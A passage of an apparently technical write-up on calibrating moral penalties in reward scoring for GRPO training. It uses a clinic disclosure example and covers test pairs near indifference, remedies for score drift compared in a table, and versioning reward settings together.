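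Suitable pairs are scarce. Under the same normal distribution, disclosure leads by 2.1 to 2.5 on about 1.2% of prompts, so collecting 100 pairs would take about 8,500 prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses a similar shortage in testing language models. It keeps an item only if at least one reference model succeeds on it 20% to 80% of the time, and it writes new items near the boundary when a model falls outside the range that existing items cover. The clinic could take an agreed case and change one detail at a time, such as how urgently the person needs the result, until the two totals are nearly equal.

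People also disagree most about close cases. Staff who are unanimous about the paramedic may split over the housemate, so developers may have to accept pairs with a clear majority and record how large it was. If they adjust c repeatedly until the test passes, they are fitting c to the test pairs, so they should keep some pairs back for a final check.

Passing this test shows that the right response scores higher than the violation, but not what a trained policy will do. A violation can score lower than the right response and still get a positive advantage in GRPO. Developers should therefore also sample full groups from the current policy for the prompts in those pairs and check whether violations have positive advantages.

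### Choosing among them

| Remedy | What it holds constant | Change it absorbs | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor cases | The exchange rate in old points | A uniform stretch and shift, or one per topic | Saved scores for about 40 or more pairs, kept out of training | The anchors change differently from other cases |
| Frozen statistics | The scale measured on the starting policy | Policy drift, and a new scorer if developers measure again | Saved responses that include enough violations | The statistics go stale, or clipping hides large differences |
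| Bounded transformation | The most that a moral score can add above the reference | Stretching among good responses | A reference response for each prompt | Poor compliant options, or moral reasons of very different strength |
| Refitted penalty | The outcomes of agreed cases | A uniform stretch | Pairs with an agreed winner | No single penalty fits all the pairs |
| Release test | Nothing, since it only detects change | None | Agreed pairs near indifference | Too few pairs, or repeated tuning to the test |

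Corrections that work separately can cause an error when combined. If one engineer converts the new scores back to the old scale and another raises c from 2 to 5, either change would be right alone, but together they set the exchange rate at 5 old points instead of 2. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises teams to treat thresholds and normalization as part of the reward function and to version them together with the reward model. The clinic would therefore keep the scorer's version, the penalty, the conversion and the anchor scores used for it in a single record, so that nobody can change one without seeing the others.
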